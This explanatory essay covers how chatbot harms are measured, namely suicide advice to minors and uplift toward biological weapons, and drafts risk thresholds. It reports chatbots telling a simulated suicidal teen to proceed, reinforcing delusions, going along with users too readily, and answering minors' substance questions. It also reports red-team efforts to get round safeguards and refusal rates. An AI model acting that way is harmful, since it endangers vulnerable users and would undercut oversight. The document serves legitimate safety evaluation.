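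The zero at the highest level also did not hold when journalists tried questions from the study. In Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, both chatbots responded to some questions at that level. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, notes that the study had used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Other versions of the same products can behave differently. The review covers four studies that compared chatbots with clinical benchmarks. Like McBain's study, they found that chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk and failed in between.

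McBain's test asked questions one at a time, without saying who was asking. Two other tests in 2025 used simulated teenagers. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots. Ten were general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 15 were companion chatbots, which play a character or act as a friend. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

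| Share of conversations | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that one chatbot told the simulated suicidal teenager to go ahead. The gap between the two kinds of product is too large to be due to chance, but the individual percentages are much less certain. The 83% is 25 conversations out of 30, so even if those were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Only a third of the conversations concerned suicide, and the researchers found similar ratings across the three situations.

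The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported worse results for ChatGPT in August 2025. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one asking about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about substance abuse. More than half of the 1,200 responses were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The group's staff wrote a fixed list of prompts to probe for failures, so the result shows that a determined 13-year-old could get harmful answers, but not how many did.

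### What has improved since

By the summer of 2026 the most blatant failures had become rare in the leading models. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It tested 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. It wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed to be difficult cases, and had each model talk with them over many turns. Automated judges scored the models on 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

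Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so it could compare old and new models directly. It found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often than older ones did. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

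Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, because the companies' apps no longer offered them. The apps might have had safeguards that the developer versions lacked, which would make the improvement look bigger than it was. But where Transluce could compare the app and developer versions of a model, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from displaying banners with crisis resources.

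OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, and Google DeepMind gave it special access to its systems. This made the simulations more realistic, but it made Transluce depend on the companies it was testing. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies, along with the transcripts and scores, so that others could check its work.

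In independent tests, researchers at Northeastern University tried to get round the safeguards of eight chatbots in hundreds of conversations about 16 mental health conditions. According to the university's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most of the models' safeguards worked for suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found serious gaps. Safeguards for most other conditions were far weaker.

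The remaining failures are harder to grade. Models in Transluce's tests still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. A model might urge the user to seek support and supply the requested text in the same reply, as Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes, so a grader who only checked for a helpline number would pass the reply.

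### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts rather than stating them. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested how chatbots respond to teenagers and found that the chatbots missed warning signs scattered through a conversation, instead following a tangent or suggesting a medical explanation. The company Mpathic found the same weakness in 2026 when it tested six leading models on 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, that 50 clinicians had designed. The models handled explicit statements of risk better than indirect ones, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, which also reports that AI developers pay Mpathic for advice.

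Even a chatbot that recognises the danger may do too little about it. The most detailed measurements of this are in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), by a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, they also listed what a good reply should do or avoid, and weighted each item from 1 to 20 by importance. A model's score for a conversation is the weight of the items it satisfied divided by the total weight of all the items. If the items were weighted 20, 10, 5 and 5, a reply that missed only the item weighted 10 would score 30 out of 40, or 75%.

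The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%, but this is partly circular because the clinicians could see the lists while revising. The models were good at avoiding harmful content but much worse at actively helping. The median score was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content, 82.5% for recognising the crisis, 70.3% for providing resources and 46.0% for de-escalation.

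In 35.3% of the conversations where a model recognised the crisis as the clinicians wanted, it left out at least one resource or safety step they had specified. Most of these replies offered some other way to reach human help, so the 35.3% figure overstates how often a model offered none. In 5.5% of the conversations with an omission, the model never offered any way to reach human help.

A regulator could pass or fail the same model depending on which of these numbers it used. If the limit were a 5% failure rate, a model with the median score of 94.5% on avoiding harmful content would just miss it. If the regulator counted a reply as correct only when it satisfied every item on the list, the median model would fail almost 98% of conversations, and even the best would fail 60%.

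The researchers used three language models as graders and took the majority verdict on each item. This panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64). A majority vote smooths out individual errors, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the models are better judges than clinicians. The clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply recognised the crisis. Some wanted the chatbot to name the distress explicitly, while others accepted replies that showed understanding without naming it.

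Long conversations are another problem. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each in which testers tried to make one small Google model misbehave. The model misbehaved in 18 of them, most often by going along with the user too readily. OpenAI, however, estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

The results may be compatible, because small failure rates add up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being bad, a conversation with 40 replies would have a 33% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Anyone setting a failure-rate threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to replies, conversations or people.

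### From a bad answer to a death

All of these tests measure only the chatbot's reply. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*. Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots based on language models and listed 22 types of harm. They concluded that it remains unclear how often failures such as telling users what they want to hear occur, and how they affect users. Julian De Freitas, who studies how people interact with AI at Harvard Business School, told Science News that it would be very useful to know whether the average teenager is at risk or the upsetting cases are extreme exceptions.

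Comparing suicides among teenagers who use a chatbot and teenagers who don't would not show whether the chatbot raises or lowers the risk, because teenagers who ask a chatbot about suicide are already at higher risk than those who never do. More of them would die even if the chatbot helped. Randomly assigning teenagers to use the chatbot or go without would remove this bias, but suicide is too rare for a trial of practical size to detect an effect.

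Statisticians estimate the number of people needed in each group, *n*, from the rate of the outcome without the chatbot, *p₁*, and the rate with it, *p₂*:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which researchers call 80% power. About 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, and the rate is lower among younger teenagers. If a chatbot raised a rate of 10 in 100,000 by 10%, *p₁* would be 0.00010 and *p₂* would be 0.00011. The study would need about 16.5 million teenagers in each group for a year. The two groups together would outnumber the roughly 30 million Americans aged 13 to 19.

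The study would have to be that large because the extra deaths would be few compared with the variation expected by chance. Researchers would expect about 1,650 suicides in one group and 1,815 in the other, a difference of 165. Chance alone would make that difference vary by around 59 in either direction.

The table applies the formula to other outcomes. The rates for hospital-treated self-harm and suicidal thoughts are round numbers for illustration.

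| Outcome over a year | Rate without chatbot | Rate with chatbot | Teenagers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, 1% rise | 10 per 100,000 | 10.1 per 100,000 | 1.6 billion |
| Suicide, 10% rise | 10 per 100,000 | 11 per 100,000 | 16.5 million |
| Suicide, doubled | 10 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 |
| Hospital-treated self-harm, 10% rise | 200 per 100,000 | 220 per 100,000 | 820,000 |
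| Serious suicidal thoughts, 10% rise | 20% | 22% | 6,500 |

Among 10 million teenage users of a chatbot, about 1,000 would die by suicide each year anyway. A limit of ten added deaths a year would therefore correspond to the top row, and no study could determine whether the company was complying. A large company could run a study big enough to detect a doubling, though, so a doubling is worth looking for even if nobody expects one.

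### Choosing a proxy

The bottom row of the table shows why researchers are likely to use suicidal thoughts as their measure, as the FDA did in effect with antidepressants. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit 13,000 teenagers, with their parents' consent, and give half of them an updated model. A few months later, it could ask all of them about suicidal thoughts with a standard questionnaire. Nobody would have to go without a chatbot, since the company would be comparing two versions of one.

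Such a trial would miss some important effects. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so a model could reduce the thoughts without changing the number of deaths. It could also comfort most users but give a few of them information that made an attempt more likely to be fatal, so that average scores improved while deaths rose. Hospital-treated self-harm is more closely linked to death and depends less on what teenagers choose to report, but a trial measuring it would need more than a hundred times as many participants and access to their medical records.

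A regulator would learn more by combining proxies than by choosing one. It could test chatbots for rare dangerous replies, audit real conversations to find out how often such replies reach users, and run trials with questionnaires to see whether users feel better or worse. None of these methods would give a number of deaths. But if all three results improved or all three worsened after an update, the regulator would have reasonable grounds for thinking that the risk had changed in the same direction.

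### Knowing which users are minors

A company that wants a stricter limit for minors must know which users are minors. McBain suggested that chatbots might answer minors' questions about suicide only up to the medium level of risk and adults' questions up to the high level, and never answer questions at the very high level. In 2025 most chatbots could not have applied such a rule. Brewster and colleagues found that only 9 of the 25 they tested had any standard procedure for verifying age, and they counted asking for a date of birth as one. Thirteen set a minimum age of 18, and ten set it at 13.

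Poor age checks also distort the measurements. If a company calculates its failure rate for minors only from accounts it has identified as belonging to minors, it leaves out every teenager who gave a false date of birth. Some of them may have done so to get the less cautious version meant for adults. Their bad outcomes would then appear in the adult figures, and the product could look safer for minors than it is because the most vulnerable were missing from the sample.

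Tests with simulated users avoid this problem because the researchers choose each user's age. Rein and colleagues labelled each conversation by whether the user was under or over 18 and released half of them, so a regulator could calculate a separate failure rate for minors from that half. But a model does not necessarily respond more cautiously when the prompt mentions a minor. The Northeastern researchers asked one chatbot how an underage girl should take substances, and it replied at length.

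OpenAI has also added alerts for parents when a teenager appears to be in acute distress. A company spokesperson called them "industry-leading" in a statement to Education Week (2025). An alert might bring help to a teenager who had told nobody else. Alerts might also discourage other teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, in which case the company would detect fewer crises even though no fewer were occurring.

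### Evidence that chatbots help

Some suicidal people say that a chatbot helped them. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and published the results in *npj Mental Health Research* in 2024. Thirty, or 3%, said without being asked about it directly that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The respondents were adults who were still using Replika, so the survey left out anyone who had given up on it or died. It also had no comparison group, and some of the thirty might have recovered anyway. But individual accounts of harm also rest on a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot, so it is hard to take them seriously while dismissing all thirty accounts of benefit.

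Trials offer stronger evidence about less severe distress. McBain pointed to a clinical trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, in which participants improved significantly on several measures. That trial enrolled adults, and its results may not apply well to general-purpose chatbots. McBain also described a study supporting a product marketed to schools. The study had no control group and had data from only 40 or 50 of 3,000 students. Their distress was slightly lower after one month, but after three months it was no lower than at the start. McBain thought that chatbots might eventually treat depression and anxiety, but that nobody should yet feel comfortable with them handling people who need an emergency response.

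People who need an emergency response talk to chatbots anyway, so an estimate of the risk should count the effect of good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose 100,000 minors at serious risk consult a chatbot in a year, and 5% of them get a bad answer that raises their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. The bad answers cause five deaths. If each of the other 95,000 minors gets an answer that lowers the chance by 1 in 20,000, the chatbot also prevents about five deaths, so the total barely changes. If good answers lower the chance by 1 in 10,000 instead, the chatbot prevents nine or ten deaths and causes five.

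Nobody has measured either effect, and both depend on what the minors would have done otherwise. A good answer prevents far more deaths if the teenagers would have told no one than if they would have called a helpline. Making the chatbot refuse all 100,000 would avoid the five deaths from bad answers, but if the minors would have told no one, it would also lose the nine or ten lives that good answers would have saved.

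## Measuring how much a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon

Researchers who study suicide advice can audit real conversations, but those who study biological weapons have almost no attacks to count and can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. So they test how well a model answers relevant questions, compare how well people do harmless work with and without the model, and ask forecasters what the results imply for the chance of an epidemic.

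### What virology tests measure

The best-known test of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions describe problems in virology laboratories and ask what went wrong or what to do next. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one new model's results, the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

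Virologists average only 22.1%, partly because they must pick out every correct statement in a list to get credit for a question. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. By September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it offers to vetted organisations.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. The full test has 279 questions, so a score near 58% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on those, about the same as on the whole test, but this subset would overstate the ability of a model that reads text better than images.

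A low score is some reassurance, because a model that can't answer such questions probably can't coach a beginner through the work. A high score is less informative, because it shows only that the model can answer questions that experts wrote. A beginner would have to think of the right question, notice when the answer was wrong and do the work by hand. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average. Its recent models score so far above that mark that the test no longer provides any reassurance and is of little use for judging how much more dangerous each new model is.

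### Trials of planning and computer work

An uplift trial gives some participants a language model and others only the internet, then compares their work. In a study that RAND published in January 2024, 12 small teams, eight of which could use a language model, spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the teams with a model and those without.

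OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each comparison included only about 25 people with access and 25 without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

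The results changed as models improved. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, covers trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Each group had only about ten people, so each average was uncertain by about 13 points either way. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards.

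A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern across eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best help available.

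### A laboratory trial of novices

Tests of planning and question answering leave out the manual laboratory work, which many biologists consider the main obstacle. Early laboratory studies, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) from Los Alamos National Laboratory, were too small or too short to establish whether chatbots help with that work.

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only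 the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond training in safety and in using language models. Their main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

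Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial was compatible with the models doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, but it was more informative about large absolute gains. The counts give a 95% interval for the difference in success rates from about ten percentage points worse with a model to about seven points better. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had earlier used a gain of ten points among science graduates as a capability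 threshold for a more demanding task. The models of mid-2025 probably did not provide a gain that large within eight weeks.

The language models did seem to help somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

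The trial could have overstated the danger because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks that the organisers had simplified. It could also have understated the danger, since participants couldn't study at home and a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a technique more clearly than text.

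#### Manual skill or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to trace many failures in the DNA task to the wrong choice of materials. Some readers had taken the trial's result as evidence that the need for manual skill protects society from amateurs. The trial recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so fewer people failed at the bench than the count of 56 had suggested.

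That 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. But the models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect even if the novices were no better at the manual work.

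Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial is some evidence against this, since more than nine in ten participants failed at a simplified version of the work. But that failure rate is much less reassuring if many people try.

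### What the newest models can do

Anthropic's 2026 assessments supersede the reassuring early results. The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 tested models that are now far out of date, and the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it reached a similar conclusion about the capabilities of Fable 5, its model for the general public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

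OpenAI put all three of its GPT-5.6 models in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The rating can be a precaution. When OpenAI gave its earlier ChatGPT agent the same rating, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the category describes.

As part of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, outside experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2 (help that saves an expert meaningful time). Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them, and with so few experts, a different panel could easily have produced a different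 median.

In another exercise, five teams each paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease, a harmless substitute for weapons work. Two teams had experts in plant disease, but the best team without one outscored one of the two on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. No team worked without it, so their impression is the only evidence on that point.

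The model still made serious mistakes. Its plans were too optimistic, it guessed some quantities, and its answers understated practical obstacles until a user challenged them. Users with relevant knowledge caught more of these errors, while others left them in their work. The same model may therefore help a trained biologist much more than a novice, so a single uplift figure can't describe both.

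In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another 16-hour planning exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days in an exercise using Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team with relevant expertise.

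### What forecasters expect

None of these tests measures the chance of an attack. To estimate that, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records about the risk in 2028. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to about 0.4%.

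Most participants didn't expect models to surpass people on the virology test until after 2030, but a test of existing models showed that they already had. The participants could still be right about how AI would affect epidemics, but this error is a reason to treat those forecasts with caution.

The laboratory trial provided a more direct check on forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results.

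| Predicted share completing all three tasks (median) | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions although they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups may be partly chance.

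The participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. The imagined fivefold gain in novices' success raised the estimated risk less than fivefold. This is reasonable because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on what novices can do.

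Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Seeing one another's forecasts and the trial's results brought the participants closer to agreement, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. Such epidemics are also too rare for anyone to check the forecasts against real events before relying on them.

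### From attempts to deaths

A risk threshold requires an estimate of harm. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three factors:

added deaths a year = attempts a year × added chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose somebody attempts an attack once every ten years, a chatbot raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The chatbot then adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years, and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

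Each of the three numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Factor | Tenfold lower | Central guess | Tenfold higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Added chance of success | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Added deaths a year | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

The highest result is a million times the lowest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns of this problem with rare catastrophes, where an estimate may give a "very broad plausible range" rather than a clear line.

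All three guesses are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 0.2 to 540 deaths a year. The median is 10, but the average is about 190, because a few very bad combinations raise it far more than the good ones lower it. A company could therefore report 10 and a regulator 190 from the same assumptions. Expected deaths normally means the average, so a threshold stated in expected deaths should use the higher figure.

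#### What the evidence says about each factor

Uplift trials mainly help estimate how much a chatbot adds to the chance of success. Calculating that from a ratio such as 4.16 or 1.42 also requires knowing the chance of success without the chatbot. If the chatbot in the example doubled a 0.01% chance instead of a 1% chance, it would add 0.1 deaths a year instead of 10.

Help from a chatbot could also encourage more people to attempt an attack. If the chatbot doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, successful attacks would rise from 0.001 to 0.004 a year. That would add 30 deaths a year, three times as many as if it doubled only the chance of success. A laboratory trial can't detect an increase in attempts, because the organisers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

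Evidence about attempts is particularly poor. The five cases of worrying research that Anthropic described can't simply go into the formula as five attempts, since nobody has shown that the scientists meant harm. The cases also come from one company's users and leave out anyone the company failed to notice.

Righetti estimates the yearly number of attempts from the number of people who could make an epidemic virus and the share of them who might try. In the scenario with AI help and no added safeguards, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. The added people are mostly science graduates, and Righetti assumes that each of them is less likely to attempt an attack than someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, and almost no data exist to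 test it.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate was 8,000 expected deaths a year with AI help, compared with Righetti's 14,000. Without AI help, both estimates were about 2,000. The close agreement is somewhat reassuring about the arithmetic, but the reviewers had read the same report and faced the same lack of data. Their 90% range with AI help was still wide, from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year.

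### How safeguards and DNA screening change the estimate

Companies usually remove safeguards before they test for dangerous capabilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The tested model is therefore more dangerous than the one the public uses. If safeguards kept nine in ten would-be attackers from getting useful help, the added deaths in the example would fall from ten a year to one.

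Tests of safeguards don't directly measure the share of attacks prevented. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model correctly answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse over 90%. The real protection could be weaker than 66% suggests, because an attacker can try again after a refusal, or stronger, because an attacker would need many answers and repeated suspicious questions might lead the company to close the account. Estimating the share of attacks prevented from the refusal rate would require knowing how attackers behave.

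Stricter safeguards also block legitimate research, since the same answer may help somebody develop a treatment or a weapon. Anthropic deals with this by giving vetted organisations access to Mythos. The estimate then depends on how well both the vetting and the filters work. Vetting has to let in working scientists, so people like those in Anthropic's five cases might pass it.

Some defences act outside the chatbot. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If this screening halved every attacker's chance of success, the chance in the example would fall from 1% to 0.5% without the chatbot and from 2% to 1% with it. The chatbot would then add five deaths a year instead of ten. Deaths from attacks without a chatbot would also fall from ten to five, which even perfect chatbot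 safeguards couldn't achieve because they can prevent only the deaths that the chatbot adds.

The risk from a chatbot can therefore change even if the chatbot stays the same. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Closing these gaps would lower the estimated risk from every model. A model that helped attackers get past screening would raise the estimate again, so Anthropic also tests for this ability. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

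### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Publishing everything about these tests could help an attacker. A full record of an expert's session with a model might contain the advice that the safeguards are meant to block, and a list of the questions a filter missed would show where the filter is weak. Companies therefore have a good reason to withhold some evidence. They also have a commercial reason to withhold embarrassing evidence, and an outsider who sees only a blacked-out page can't tell which reason applied.

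Anthropic published its August 2026 assessment in redacted form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the scope of the redactions, so readers know what sort of material is missing but can't check it. Outside testers may see more, but usually only if the company invites them. SecureBio, for example, thanked OpenAI for the opportunity to test GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that disliked a tester's findings could decline to invite that tester again.

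Secrecy can also distort the published record. Researchers can safely report that a model failed to help novices, but if it helped them a great deal, they would have to consider whether publishing that result would alert attackers to the model's usefulness. Active Site had an advisory board that assessed this risk and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the board. Nothing suggests that the board suppressed anything. But if other groups publish reassuring trials and keep alarming ones private, anyone who averages the published results will underestimate the risk.

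Some of the missing information would be safe to publish. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic didn't make clear how high a score would have led it to judge Mythos 5.2 more dangerous. Publishing that score would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, asked the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

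Medical researchers routinely register a trial's main outcome before they see the results, as Hong and colleagues did. An AI company could likewise publish its method and pass mark before testing a model, then give the full results to inspectors with security clearance and publish only the inspectors' verdict. The public could then see whether the company had changed the pass mark, but would have to trust the inspectors about the result.

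## Turning a measurement into a rule

A usable threshold has to specify seven things: the harmful event, the unit of exposure, the baseline, the level, the required confidence, who measures, and what follows a breach. If only the pass mark is published in advance, two inspectors could still disagree about whether a company had met it, because they counted different replies, used different baselines or wanted different amounts of evidence.

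Most published proposals leave several of these open. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend treating a model as intolerably risky if it is "substantially more useful" for biological and similar weapons than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. That gives a clear baseline, but they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, so two experts could read the same uplift trial and reach opposite conclusions. Their recommendations on toxicity mention chatbots that encourage users to take their own lives, but the limit they propose there concerns illegal content, large-scale violence and human rights violations, and a chatbot that harmed one teenager at a time might never cross it.

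### Two drafts

The table gives a complete draft for each harm. Both are invented.

| Part | Suicide advice to minors | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | A reply that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it, sent to a user under 18 who has shown signs of suicidal intent | An attack that kills 1,000 or more people and would not have succeeded without the company's chatbot |
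| Unit of exposure | One conversation with such a user | One year, counting all users worldwide |
| Baseline | None: every such reply counts, whatever other chatbots do | What attackers could do with the internet and textbooks but no chatbot |
| Level | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Required confidence | The 95% upper bound is below the level | The average of the estimated range is below the level |
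| Who measures | An accredited outside tester, who chooses the conversations | A government body with access to secret intelligence |
| After a breach | The company tells the regulator at once, and withdraws the model from minors if it can't fix the fault in 30 days | The company withholds the model until stronger safeguards bring the estimate below the level |

A threshold's definition of the harmful event determines which deaths count. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They think this test alone would include too many remote effects, so a threshold might cover only harm that comes directly from using the model. The biological draft has this limit. The suicide draft counts replies instead of deaths, so applying it doesn't require deciding what caused a death.

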